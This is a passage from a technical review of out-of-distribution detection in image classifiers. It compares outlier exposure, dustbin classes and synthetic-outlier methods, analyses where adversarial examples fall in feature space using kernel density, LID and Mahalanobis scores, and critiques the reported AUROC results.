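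$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \operatorname{avg}\left(\lVert h_{\text{out}}\rVert - s^2\alpha\, r_{\text{in}}\right)^2 + \lambda\,\operatorname{avg}\,\max\left(0,\; r_{\text{in}} - \lVert h_{\text{in}}\rVert\right)^2 .$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy, $s$ is the synthetic vector's largest cosine with a class mean, $r_{\text{in}}$ is the average length for known images, and $\alpha$ is normally 0.2. The last term lengthens the features of known images when they are shorter than average. The Objectosphere loss also acts on length, but it pulls every outlier to the origin. GEODE lets outliers that point towards a class keep some length, to keep the distances around that class informative.

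Two of the preprint's theorems formalise this aim, and both follow quickly from the definition. Shortening a vector to a positive length changes it less than shrinking it to zero, so the maximum change in its distances to other vectors is also smaller. According to another theorem, shuffled features average out to the global mean, which is perpendicular to every centred class mean. The proof of perpendicularity omits a term, and the result fails without a further assumption. For example, with one feature and two classes whose means are 0 and 2, the global mean is 1 and points in the same direction as the second centred mean. The result holds if all the class means have the same length before centring.

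A more practical difficulty is that the targets are much shorter than real outliers, although Abrahao writes that they steer synthetic features to where real outliers lie. Real outliers had a relative length of 0.833 and a cosine of 0.714. For that cosine, the formula sets a target of only 10% of the known length, and even a vector pointing straight at a class mean gets 20%. The average shuffled vector had a cosine of 0.096, for which the target is practically zero. If GEODE helps, it is probably by making the network's features shorter for unfamiliar combinations in general.

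It does help somewhat. These are the AUROC values on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10:

| Training | Highest probability | Energy | Neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 88.03 | 87.58 | 90.64 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.91 | 93.44 | 88.93 |
| Null-space training | 93.75 | 93.74 | 14.38 |
| GEODE | 90.30 | 92.30 | 89.04 |
| GEODE with outlier exposure | 95.02 | 95.28 | 94.79 |

GEODE improved both scores based on class outputs and slightly worsened the one based on neighbour distance, though real outliers still gave better results on class outputs. Combining the two looks best, but the combination's neighbour score is uncertain because another table in the preprint gives 91.02% for a variant without the last term of the loss. On 200 classes of ImageNet, GEODE did slightly worse than vanilla training when scored by highest probability, at 82.28% against 83.34%.

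Outlier exposure lowered the neighbour score here, although Wu and colleagues found that it moved unfamiliar images much further from the class means. Their test images were mostly far-OOD, such as house numbers and textures. Outlier exposure could move such images far from the known classes but leave images that closely resemble a known class near that class. A near-OOD test contains many more of these similar images.

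### Separate subspaces for known images and outliers

*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents RecOE, a method that learns one low-dimensional subspace for known images and another for outliers while retraining the network, so where outliers should go is not fixed in advance. RecOE first scales every feature vector to length 1, so its detection score cannot use length. For each subspace, it then subtracts that group's mean from the vector and computes the *reconstruction error*, the squared length of the part outside the subspace. The score is the error in the outlier subspace minus the error in the known one. An image with an error of 0.8 in the outlier subspace and 0.1 in the known one scores 0.7 and counts as familiar.

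The training loss lowers each group's error in its own subspace, raises it in the other up to a set margin, and penalises overlap between the two subspaces. On CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues report an AUROC of 98.68% for this method, against 97.53% for outlier exposure and 95.43% for null-space training. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, their method accepted 4.36% of OOD images, outlier exposure 13.76% and null-space training 8.95%. Null-space training beat outlier exposure at this threshold but had a lower AUROC, as it did in Wu and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 results. It may separate most outliers from known images but leave a few that look more familiar than many known images.

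The difference was larger on ImageNet with 1,000 classes, where RecOE reached an AUROC of 91.06% and outlier exposure reached 81.58%. Shen and colleagues also froze an ordinary ImageNet network and learned only the two subspaces, which gave 88.18%, compared with 76.67% for the network's highest probability alone. The directions of the ordinary network's features therefore already contained much of the information needed for detection. The outliers added little in this setting, since a refined Mahalanobis detector that uses no outliers reached 88.14% on the same network.

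RecOE's advantage depends on the outliers being different enough from the known images. In one test, Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as known and 800 others as outliers. RecOE still accepted fewer OOD images than plain outlier exposure at the 95% threshold (63.57% against 69.17%), but its AUROC was five points lower, at 80.78%.

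## Where adversarial examples lie when feature space is measured

In an ordinary network, unfamiliar photographs tend to fall between the classes in feature space, with somewhat shorter feature vectors than known images. Adversarial examples have no typical position, because where they fall depends on what the attacker wants the altered image to achieve.

Suppose that in the toy network typical cats have the features (2, 1), typical dogs have (2, 3), and an attacker can change the features directly. DeepFool moves a cat to the nearest point where the cat and dog scores tie, (1.5, 1.5), and slightly past it. The network now classifies it as a dog, but it lies about 0.71 from the typical cat and 1.58 from the typical dog. The C&W attack with a margin $\kappa$ of 1 looks for the nearest point where the dog score leads both other scores by at least 1. That point is (2, 3), the features of a typical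 dog. An attack that keeps raising the dog score could go on to (5, 10), where "dog" leads by 4 but there are no real dogs nearby, so an input can be deep inside a class's region and still be far from its training images.

### Copying the features of another image

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, gave the attacker the most control over position. They start from a source image $I_s$ and a guide image $I_g$, and look for a slightly altered source whose features match the guide's:

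$$I_\alpha = \arg\min_I \lVert \phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g)\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert I - I_s\rVert_\infty < \delta .$$

Here $\phi_k(I)$ is the vector of activations at layer $k$. The constraint keeps every pixel value within $\delta$ of its value in the source image. The researchers usually set $\delta$ to 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, which leaves the picture looking almost unchanged. The formula does not include a class label.

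The main tests used CaffeNet, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet, and matched features in its last hidden layer. In 100 random pairs of source and guide, the network never gave the altered image the source's label, and it gave it the guide's label in 95% of cases. In a test with over 20,000 pairs and $\delta = 5$, the attack cut the image's feature distance to the guide by at least a fifth in all but 0.1% of pairs. With $\delta = 10$, only 8% of altered images were as close to their source as two images of the source's class are on average. Many were closer to their guide than real images of the guide's class are to their own nearest neighbours.

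Sabour and colleagues also tested whether these features look unusual. They fitted a flat Gaussian model to 15 real images near the guide, found that the altered images fit it well, and concluded that the altered images are inliers, meaning their features resemble those of natural images. The good fit is not very surprising, because they centred the model on the guide and the attack had already placed the altered images very close to it.

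The result still matters for the idea that adversarial examples are a kind of OOD input. An altered image may be out-of-distribution in input space, because no camera would produce it, while its features lie among those of ordinary images of the wrong class. The output layer computes every score from these features, including the dustbin's if there is one. If the altered image's features matched the guide's exactly, an augmented network could reject the altered image only if it also rejected the guide. Outlier training could help by changing the earlier layers so that a small change in the pixels no longer produces a match, but Sabour and colleagues tested only networks without outlier training.

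The match is also limited to certain layers and to one network. Pictures reconstructed from the lower layers' activations looked more like the source, while those from the higher layers looked more like the guide. A detector that uses several layers could pick up this mismatch. Other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images on average, but usually not as the guide's class.

### Kernel density

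Most attacks do not aim for a particular feature vector, so their examples may cross the boundary without getting close to the wrong class's training images. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, tried to detect this with a kernel density estimate. For an image $x$ that the network assigns to class $t$, they compute

$$\hat K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} e^{-\lVert h(x) - h(x_i)\rVert^2/\sigma^2},$$

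where $X_t$ contains the training images of class $t$, $h$ is the feature vector in the last hidden layer, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. With a single training dog at (2, 3) and $\sigma = 1$, the DeepFool cat has a density of 0.08 and the C&W cat has a density of 1. A density threshold would catch the DeepFool example and miss the other.

The researchers added a second measure for examples that density misses. They ran each image through the network 50 times, with a random selection of units switched off each time, and measured how much the output varied. They call this variance the network's uncertainty.

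One of their attacks, the basic iterative method (BIM), repeats small gradient-sign steps. They ran it in two versions. BIM-A stops as soon as the label changes, and BIM-B continues for a fixed number of steps, well past the boundary. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with each adversarial example compared to its original image:

| Attack | Average change ($L_2$) | Density fell (%) | Uncertainty rose (%) |
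|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 2.74 | 70.1 | 74.7 |
| BIM-A | 0.48 | 76.4 | 83.4 |
| BIM-B | 2.14 | 98.8 | 4.0 |
| C&W | 2.70 | 92.4 | 92.9 |

BIM-A examples usually had higher uncertainty than their originals, as we would expect close to a boundary. BIM-B examples almost always had lower uncertainty, so the network was very consistent in its wrong answer, but their density was almost always lower too. Like the point (5, 10) in the toy network, they seem to lie well inside the wrong class's region but away from its training images. Random noise of the same size does not explain the drop in density, since 99.1% of BIM-B examples also had a lower density than a noisy copy of the same image.

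The result in the C&W row is less certain. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner compared CIFAR images with the closest adversarial examples they could find. In 80% of cases the adversarial example had a higher density than the original, the opposite of what Feinman and colleagues found. The two studies used different attacks, which may explain part of the disagreement. Feinman and colleagues used the $L_0$ version of C&W, which changes few pixels but can change each one a lot.

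In many dimensions, an example near the boundary can easily have a higher density than a real image. In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of 512 directions, two images of the same class are typically 16 apart. A point 2.5 from the class's centre, without this random variation, is only about 11.6 from a typical image, so its kernel density is higher than a real image's. An attack could raise the density in this way if it reduces the normal variation in the features as it moves them towards a boundary. This may be what happened with the C&W examples, but that is a guess.

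*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared average distances in feature space and found that the great majority of adversarial images had moved close to real images of the target class. Many were also far from real images of their original class.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, looked at how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. In a plane, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples its area. In $m$ dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by $2^m$, so the growth rate reveals the dimension. If $F(r)$ is the probability that a random data point lies within distance $r$ of $x$, the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at that distance is

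$$\text{LID}(r) = \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)} ,$$

and the LID of $x$ is the limit as $r$ goes to zero. If $F(r)$ is proportional to $r^m$, this gives exactly $m$. In practice, $F$ is unknown, so the researchers estimate the LID from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = \frac{k}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_k)} .$$

Neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimate of 1.7, while neighbours at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give 8.5. In the researchers' example, a normal point and an adversarial one have the same kernel density (0.92) and the same average distance to their neighbours (0.19), but LID estimates of 1.53 and 4.36.

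Ma and colleagues expect adversarial examples to have a high LID because an attack can change every pixel, which moves the image off the thin surface where real images lie. Its neighbours are then likely to come from several classes. But a high estimate may only mean that the point stands slightly apart from a cluster. Its nearest neighbours are then at almost equal distances from it, like the second set above, which makes the estimate high whatever the dimension of the space around it.

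A small classifier trained on estimates of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) from every layer of a CIFAR-10 network detected adversarial examples better than kernel density did. For an attack that stops at the decision boundary, its AUROC was 82.51%, compared with 68.38% for kernel density. For an attack that continues past the boundary, the scores were 99.78% and 98.70%, and for Carlini-Wagner examples they were 98.94% and 91.35%. Noisy images had nearly the same LID as clean ones, so altered pixels alone did not explain the results.

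The difference between adversarial and normal images appeared only in the later, fully connected layers and was largest in the output probabilities. LID is therefore weaker evidence of where adversarial examples lie in feature space than the overall AUROC suggests.

How well LID works also depends on which network the attacker uses. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found that LID is ineffective for adversarial examples computed on another network. Most tests of augmented networks use such black-box examples, so Ma and colleagues' results may not apply to those tests.

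### Mahalanobis distance

Kernel density and LID both treat all directions in feature space equally. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, instead take account of how much real images vary in each direction. They compute the mean features $\mu_c$ of every class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes the variation of training images around their class means. The score is

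$$M(x) = \max_c \, -(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c) ,$$

the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. Suppose that features vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.5 along another. Moving 2 units from the class mean along the first axis gives a squared distance of 1, and moving 2 units along the second gives 16. An attack that pushes the features in a direction where real images hardly vary is therefore easy to detect, even if the push is small.

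Lee and colleagues computed this score at several layers and combined the results with weights learned from adversarial examples. The next table shows the AUROC on CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer ResNet. In the rows marked "FGS only", the detector learned from fast-gradient-sign examples alone.

| Measure | Fast gradient sign | BIM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and confidence | 81.21 | 82.28 | 81.07 | 55.93 |
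| LID | 99.69 | 96.28 | 88.51 | 82.23 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.94 | 99.57 | 91.57 | 95.84 |
| Kernel density and confidence, FGS only | 83.51 | 16.16 | 76.80 | 56.30 |
| LID, FGS only | 99.69 | 95.38 | 71.86 | 77.53 |
| Mahalanobis, FGS only | 99.94 | 98.91 | 78.06 | 93.90 |

DeepFool examples were the hardest for the Mahalanobis detector, which makes sense if they stop just past the boundary. The 16.16% for BIM is far below chance, and a detector that scores that low has learned a real difference with the wrong sign. It probably learned from fast-gradient-sign examples that low confidence indicates an attack, and was then tested on BIM examples, which had higher confidence than clean images. Ma and colleagues saw the same reversal with dropout variance, which had an AUROC of 2.65% on the version of BIM that continues past the boundary.

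These values do not directly measure position in the last hidden layer, because the detector also uses earlier layers, which Lee and colleagues found often separated DeepFool examples from clean images better than the final features did. The values also vary a lot between papers. LID detected C&W examples on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 98.94% in Ma and colleagues' tests but 82.23% in these tests, which used a different network and a different implementation of the attack. None of the values in the table apply to attacks adapted to the detector.

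*Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a paper on malicious prompts to language models, still calls Mahalanobis distance a standard score for detecting both OOD inputs and adversarial examples.

### Growing noise and the distance to the classes

Abbasi measured how far adversarial examples move from the known classes as the attack gets stronger. Her measure is *coverage distance*, which she designed for choosing training outliers. For $M$ test images with features $h_j$, it is the average distance to their $k$ nearest neighbours among the training images:

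$$D = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\;\sum_{i \in N_k(j)} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert ,$$

where $N_k(j)$ contains the $k$ training images nearest to image $j$. She used $k = 4$ and the features of a vanilla network.

She then made 5,000 black-box adversarial images with the fast gradient sign method, increasing the noise up to $\epsilon = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on SVHN, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. As the noise grew, the vanilla networks made more errors. The augmented networks, trained with CIFAR-100 images as outliers, rejected more of the images, and their error rates fell towards zero.

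The coverage distance of the altered images increased over the same range. On CIFAR-10, the plotted distances run from roughly 2.2 to 3.4, compared with 1.03 for new clean images. The training outliers had a coverage distance of 2.49 for CIFAR-10 and 2.17 for SVHN. Abbasi attributes the falling error rates to the altered images passing these distances and entering the region that the dustbin class covers.

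The explanation is plausible, but distance alone cannot explain the results. House numbers have a coverage distance of 2.39 from CIFAR-10, slightly less than that of the CIFAR-100 outliers. If only distance mattered, a network with house numbers in its dustbin should start rejecting fast-gradient-sign images a little earlier than one with CIFAR-100 outliers. But in tests by Abbasi and colleagues, it rejected none. The outliers must also lie in the right directions from the known classes, which an average distance does not measure. The experiment also lacked a control with random noise of the same size.

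If the distance explanation is right, augmented networks will often fail to reject images with small, optimised changes. Suppose the dustbin in the toy network begins 2 units away from the typical cats and dogs. The DeepFool example is only 0.71 from the typical cat, so the network accepts it. The C&W example lies among the dogs and is even harder to reject, as is any image whose features match those of a real dog. Adding more far-away outliers to the training set would not change this.

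Abbasi's MNIST results fit the prediction. With letters as the only outliers, the augmented network rejected 65.19% of fast-gradient-sign images, but only 4.72% of DeepFool images and 5.99% of C&W images. The DeepFool figure warrants some caution, because 98.11% of those images also fooled a second vanilla network. That rate is surprisingly high for changes that are supposed to barely cross the boundary of the network they were computed on.

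The prediction holds less well on CIFAR-10. The network rejected 36.81% of fast-gradient-sign images, 33.20% of DeepFool images and 18.50% of C&W images, compared with 5.69% of clean test images, so even DeepFool's small changes raised the rejection rate. This may be because the CIFAR-100 outliers tend to fall between the CIFAR-10 classes, as do adversarial examples that stop at a decision boundary. The C&W attack used a margin of $\kappa = 10$, which should move the features further into the wrong class and away from these outliers.

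### What is measured in outlier-trained networks

The measurements of kernel density, LID, Mahalanobis distance and feature matching all come from vanilla networks. So do Abbasi's coverage distances, although she compares them with the error rates of augmented networks. Her evidence for where adversarial examples lie in an augmented network's own feature space consists of PCA plots and rejection rates, without distances. Wu and colleagues measured how outlier exposure moves OOD images but did not include adversarial examples.

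One could easily make the missing comparison by computing the coverage distance of the same adversarial examples in both networks' feature spaces, and dividing it by each network's distance for clean test images, since the two spaces may have different scales. A larger ratio in the augmented network would show that outlier training had moved the examples, including those the network does not reject, away from the known classes.

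On CIFAR-10, a vanilla network misclassified 63.84% of the fast-gradient-sign images. The augmented network rejected 36.81% of them, classified 31.90% correctly and misclassified 31.29%. Outlier training thus roughly halved the errors on this attack. The images that the augmented network misclassified still had features inside the region of a wrong class, but the output labels do not show how far inside.

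## Experiments that vary the training outliers

Two augmented CNNs with the same architecture, loss and known classes can reject very different images if they learned the dustbin class from different outliers. Experiments that change only the outliers isolate this effect, which comparisons of whole methods usually can't do because the loss and the network often change too.

### Outliers that surround every class

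Abbasi and colleagues argue that good outliers should surround all the known classes. As a quick check, they run each candidate set through an ordinary network and count the images assigned to each class. If the network assigns the outliers to only a few classes, the fooling regions of the other classes contain no outliers, and training is unlikely to shrink them. They therefore prefer a set that the network spreads evenly over all the classes.

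A network trained on CIFAR-10 assigned most SVHN house numbers to five of its ten classes but spread CIFAR-100 photographs more evenly. By the same check, Tiny ImageNet was a better choice than LSUN, a set of scene photographs, for a network trained on CIFAR-100.

Even counts do not guarantee that the outliers surround anything, because all the outliers in a class could lie in one corner of its region. Abbasi later proposed three measures that also use positions in a vanilla network's feature space. Let $p_c$ be the share of the $M$ outliers that the network assigns to class $c$, and let $N_k(j)$ be the set of the $k$ training images nearest to outlier $j$, out of $N$ training images in total. The first two measures are

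$$H = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c \log p_c, \qquad R = \frac{1}{N}\left|\,\bigcup_{j=1}^{M} N_k(j)\right| .$$

The *softmax-based entropy* $H$ is zero if all the outliers fall in one class and $\log K$ if they are spread evenly over the $K$ classes. The *coverage ratio* $R$ is the share of training images that are among the nearest neighbours of at least one outlier. The *coverage distance* is the average distance from the outliers to their $k$ nearest training images. She looks for a set with a high entropy and a high coverage ratio, and if two sets are similar on both, she prefers the one with the smaller coverage distance.

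Suppose the toy network has six training images, two in each class, and we test six outliers with $k = 1$. If the network classifies all six outliers as cats, the entropy is 0. With four cats, one dog and one truck it is 0.87, and with two of each it is 1.10, the maximum for three classes. In this last case, the ratio still depends on which training images are nearest to the outliers. If the two outliers in each class share a nearest training image, the six outliers cover only three of the six training images, so the ratio is 50%. If every outlier has a different nearest training image, the ratio is 100%.

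The coverage ratio ignores distance, so an outlier counts as covering its nearest neighbours even if it is very far away. Coverage distance would be just as misleading by itself. Gaussian noise had the smallest coverage distance of the candidates for CIFAR-10, but it turned out to be a poor choice.

Actual coverage was also low. Abbasi used 10,000 training images and 10,000 outliers with four neighbours each, which is enough to cover every training image four times. Yet the plotted ratios for CIFAR-10 reach only about a fifth, so many outliers must share the same few neighbours. A larger $k$ raised the ratios but did not change the ranking of the sets.

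To check the measures, Abbasi trained an augmented CNN on each candidate set and tested it on all of them. For CIFAR-10, the network trained on CIFAR-100, the set the measures ranked highest, rejected 85.10% of outliers on average, while the one trained on house numbers rejected 21.41%. With SVHN as the known classes, networks trained on the best and worst photographic sets rejected 99.88% and 47.23%, although the sets' coverage ratios differed by only a few percentage points. The measures can apparently rank sets but not predict how much their rejection rates will differ. They also ranked the better set higher in a test on city sounds, where the average rejection rates were 55.40% and 26.07%.

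The results were less clear for networks trained to give equal probabilities on outliers. On CIFAR-10, using CIFAR-100 as the training outliers gave the lowest average false-positive rate (26.13%, against 34.44% for Tiny ImageNet), but Tiny ImageNet gave a higher AUROC (93.89% against 93.03%). These averages also cover different test sets, because Abbasi left out each network's own training outliers. The network trained with CIFAR-100 outliers was therefore not tested on CIFAR-100 images, which closely resemble the known classes, while the other networks were.

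### House numbers, photographs and other outliers

The next table compares CIFAR-10 networks of the same design whose dustbin classes were trained on different images. The middle four columns show the percentage of each OOD set that the network rejected, and the last two give results on clean CIFAR-10 test images. "Blends" are averages of two training images.

| Images in the dustbin | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | SVHN | LSUN | Clean, rejected | Clean, correct |
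|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (vanilla) | – | – | – | – | – | 90.53 |
| SVHN | 3.82 | 0.55 | 99.94 | 0 | 0.07 | 91.71 |
| Adversarial examples | 0.82 | 12.08 | 0.04 | 15.90 | 0.10 | 91.66 |
| Blends | 5.00 | – | – | – | 1.55 | 90.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.30 | 65.00 | 93.44 | 85.72 | 5.69 | 88.58 |
| CIFAR-100 and blends | 96.21 | 87.49 | 92.29 | 84.80 | 8.74 | 86.65 |

The network trained with house numbers as outliers learned to reject house numbers and almost nothing else. The network trained with CIFAR-100 photographs as outliers rejected 93.44% of house numbers, though it had seen none in training, and 85.72% of LSUN scenes.

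This is strong evidence that the choice of outliers matters, but it does not show that the reason is how evenly the vanilla network spreads them across the CIFAR-10 classes. After Abbasi and colleagues removed the groups that resemble CIFAR-10's classes, the CIFAR-100 set still had 75 classes, whereas SVHN shows only digits. CIFAR-100 images are also ordinary photographs, like those in Tiny ImageNet and LSUN. The set's variety or its resemblance to the test images could explain the result just as well. A cleaner experiment would compare two equally large subsets of CIFAR-100, one that the vanilla network spreads evenly across the CIFAR-10 classes and one that it assigns to only a few of them.

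An outlier set can also pass the check and still perform badly. A CIFAR-100 network with Tiny ImageNet and blends in its dustbin rejected 99.99% of LSUN images but only 16.25% of house numbers. OpenMax, an older method that adjusts a vanilla network's confidence and applies a threshold, rejected 62.40% of the same house numbers. Without the blends, the augmented network rejected 23.61%, still far too low. The check had ranked the two candidate sets correctly, since a network with LSUN in its dustbin rejected no house numbers. But it only compares sets, and doesn't show whether the better one is good enough.

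### Outliers between the known classes

In one experiment, adversarial examples worked poorly as the only training outliers, even though many of them lie right next to the boundaries that outliers might work by marking. Abbasi and colleagues trained a dustbin class on adversarial examples made with the iterated gradient-sign attack I-FGS. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, it rejected only 0.82% of CIFAR-100 images and 0.04% of house numbers. These outliers lie close to the known images and give the network no examples of the space further out.

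The same method worked much better on MNIST, where the network rejected 80.75% of NotMNIST letters and every Omniglot character. Larger changes to the images may be part of the reason. The attacks changed pixel values by up to 0.2 on MNIST but only 0.03 on CIFAR-10, so the adversarial digits probably lay further from clean images and were a better substitute for unfamiliar images.

Making a varied set of adversarial examples also takes a lot of computation. Abbasi and colleagues use *inter-class interpolation* as a cheap substitute. They take a training image $x_i$, find its nearest neighbour $x_j$ from another class in feature space, and average the pixels:

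$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2}x_i + \tfrac{1}{2}x_j .$$

The network is trained to put the blend in the dustbin. Like an adversarial example, the blend contains features of two classes, and it should lie between them. In the toy network, with the two features as the input, a cat at (2, 1) and a dog at (2, 3) blend into (2, 2), where the cat and dog scores tie. Choosing the nearest neighbour makes the pair similar, so an attack could plausibly turn one into the other. Equal weights also matter because a blend of 90% cat and 10% dog looks almost like a clean cat, and training the network to reject it would make it reject real cats.

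The blended digits look like slightly odd digits, while the blended photographs look like double exposures. A dustbin trained on blends alone rejected 47.97% of NotMNIST letters but only 5.00% of CIFAR-100 images, so blends can't replace real outliers on CIFAR-10. Adding blends to the CIFAR-100 outliers raised the rejection rate on Tiny ImageNet from 65.00% to 87.49% but slightly lowered the rates on house numbers and LSUN. The blends were mainly meant to help the network reject adversarial examples.

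### Which outliers help most

SVHN and CIFAR-100 differ in many ways. Abrahao avoided this problem by comparing outliers from a single source, the ImageNet photographs in TIN-597. Abrahao sorted the photographs by their largest cosine similarity with a CIFAR-10 class mean in a vanilla ResNet-18, divided them into groups, and trained a network with outlier exposure on each group. The false-positive rates below are measured at a true-positive rate of 95%.

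| Training outliers | Cosine | Number | Near-OOD AUROC | False-positive rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 88.03 | 48.18 | 95.22 |
| Moderate | 0.5 to 0.7 | 1,289 | 88.82 | 38.83 | 87.93 |
| Closer | 0.7 to 0.85 | 15,526 | 93.99 | 23.96 | 93.68 |
| Most class-like | above 0.85 | 13,035 | 94.45 | 20.36 | 94.41 |
| All | – | 29,850 | 94.14 | 19.65 | 94.24 |

Training on the 13,035 most class-like outliers worked about as well as training on the whole set, while training on the moderate ones barely raised AUROC. Abrahao concludes that outlier exposure works by calibrating a boundary rather than by covering the space of possible outliers.

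However, the moderate group was only about a tenth as large as each of the others. Abrahao acknowledges that the test cannot fully separate the effects of position and sample size, and calls it qualitative evidence. The moderate group's clean accuracy was also more than seven points lower than the vanilla network's, so something may have gone wrong in training that also hurt detection.

The differences between the larger groups are too small to support a ranking. Plain outlier exposure has an AUROC of 94.91% in Abrahao's main results and 94.14% in this experiment, a wider gap than the one between the closer and the most class-like group. Training on the full set also gives a lower false-positive rate than training on the most class-like group. A much better test would be to train on 1,289 random images from each group, with several sets of starting weights.

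The test also provides little evidence about distant outliers, such as random noise or other images whose features point away from every class. The three groups add up to the full 29,850, so the test included no outlier with a cosine below 0.5.

The useful outliers were probably images that the vanilla network could easily mistake for typical members of a class, rather than images between two known classes. A cosine above 0.85 means that the features point within 32° of a class mean, whereas a point halfway between two classes in a fully collapsed ten-class network has a cosine of about 0.67.

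The slope of the outlier-exposure loss, $p_k - 1/K$, may explain this. An outlier that the network confidently classifies as a cat changes the weights a lot, while one that already has nearly equal probabilities changes them little. This could also be one reason blends had so little effect on their own, although they were put in a dustbin class, which has a different loss.

### Covering space or placing a boundary

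In a one-dimensional example, moving the training outliers closer to the known images tightens the network's boundary only on the side where the outliers lie. Suppose the known images lie between −1 and 1, and the network puts the edge of its dustbin halfway between the known images and the nearest outlier. With outliers at 11, the edge is at 6. With outliers at 2, the edge is at 1.5, so the network can now reject an image at 3. An image at −3 gets a known label in both cases because there are no outliers on that side. Adding outliers there would give the network a second boundary.

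An image's feature space has far more than two sides, and the network trained on house numbers had a very good boundary on one of them and almost none on the others. Outlier exposure showed the same pattern in Abrahao's tests with a CIFAR-100 network, where training on TIN-597 made Tiny ImageNet photographs almost perfectly detectable but did not improve detection of CIFAR-10 photographs.

A proposition in Abrahao's preprint also uses coverage as an explanation. It states that real outliers and GEODE's shuffled features work better together because the real outliers cover features with a high cosine and the shuffled ones cover those with a low cosine. However, the cosine is a single number, so two outliers with the same cosine can lie in completely different directions, and training on one may do nothing for the other.

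*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports measurements that help explain why the benefits of one outlier set may not carry over to another. For four ImageNet networks, the researchers selected the number of principal components that best separated known images from a particular OOD set. Using only these components raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one network, a vision transformer, the components chosen for one OOD set made detection worse on two others. This evidence is indirect because the networks had no outlier training. However, outlier-trained networks also learn from particular images which differences matter, and these can change from one dataset to another.

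A network sometimes barely has the features needed to detect outliers before it trains on them. The same paper describes a ResNet-18 trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. Mahalanobis distance in its feature space detected dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, little better than guessing, because nothing in training required the network to tell cats from dogs. Filling the dustbin class with other animals might teach it the difference, though images of house numbers probably would not.

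In these experiments, outliers that resemble the known classes seem to be the most useful, but they mainly improve detection of images that differ from those classes in similar ways. Neither nearness nor coverage alone is enough to make outliers useful. Noise and house numbers were closer to CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-100 was by Abbasi's measure, and adversarial examples were even closer to individual images.

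### Synthetic outliers

Collecting suitable real outliers is laborious, and they may resemble the test outliers too closely for a fair evaluation. Some methods instead make artificial outliers in feature space, where they need to generate only a vector, not a realistic image. Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS; Du et al., 2022) fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and draws vectors from its low-probability outer regions. It then trains the network to distinguish these vectors from real features by their energy.

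Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, object that real classes do not form Gaussian clouds. Their method, GCOS, measures how the features of a class actually vary. It runs PCA on them, sets aside the first components that together account for about 90% of the variance, and moves away from the class mean $\mu$ along the remaining directions:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \mu \pm \alpha v .$$

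$v$ is the chosen direction, and a vector's strangeness $S$ is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the class mean. GCOS finds the step lengths at which $S$ equals the 95th and 99th percentiles for held-out real calibration images, and draws $\alpha$ at random between them. The synthetic outliers are thus slightly stranger than nearly all real images, but not so strange that the network learns nothing from them.

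In a class with two independent Gaussian features whose standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, the first direction accounts for 94% of the variance, so GCOS places outliers along the second. The 95th and 99th percentiles of $S$ are 5.99 and 9.21, so the outliers lie between 1.22 and 1.52 from the mean. A point at the same distance along the first direction would be an ordinary member of the class. A Gaussian method that uses the same thresholds in every direction would also place outliers along the first direction, but at least 4.9 from the mean.

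GCOS then adds a loss to the usual cross-entropy. With $s$ for a strangeness score computed from the class outputs, the loss for a pair of vectors is

$$\max\left(0,\; s(h_{\text{in}}) - s(h_{\text{out}}) + m\right),$$

which is zero once the outlier scores higher than the real image by the margin $m$. The margin adapts to the spread of the scores in each training batch.

Karzanov and Detyniecki tested GCOS on OOD images from the same domain as the known ones. These are their AUROC values:

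| Known images | OOD images | No outliers | VOS | GCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in fixed colours | The same digits in other colours | 85.60 | 94.71 | 99.50 |
| Dog breeds | Similar breeds | 88.35 | 99.25 | 99.55 |
| Intact industrial objects | Defective ones | 94.86 | 80.37 | 95.61 |
| Retinas with and without diabetic disease | Retinas with other diseases | 69.74 | 70.52 | 79.23 |

VOS was much worse at detecting defective objects than training without outliers, so badly placed synthetic outliers can do harm. GCOS had the highest average AUROC of the methods compared, although NCIS, which generates outlier images with a diffusion model, did slightly better on the industrial objects. At a true-positive rate of 95%, the three false-positive rates for the dog breeds are exactly 80%, 5% and 0%. A handful of images would produce round numbers like these, so the test sets may have been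 small.

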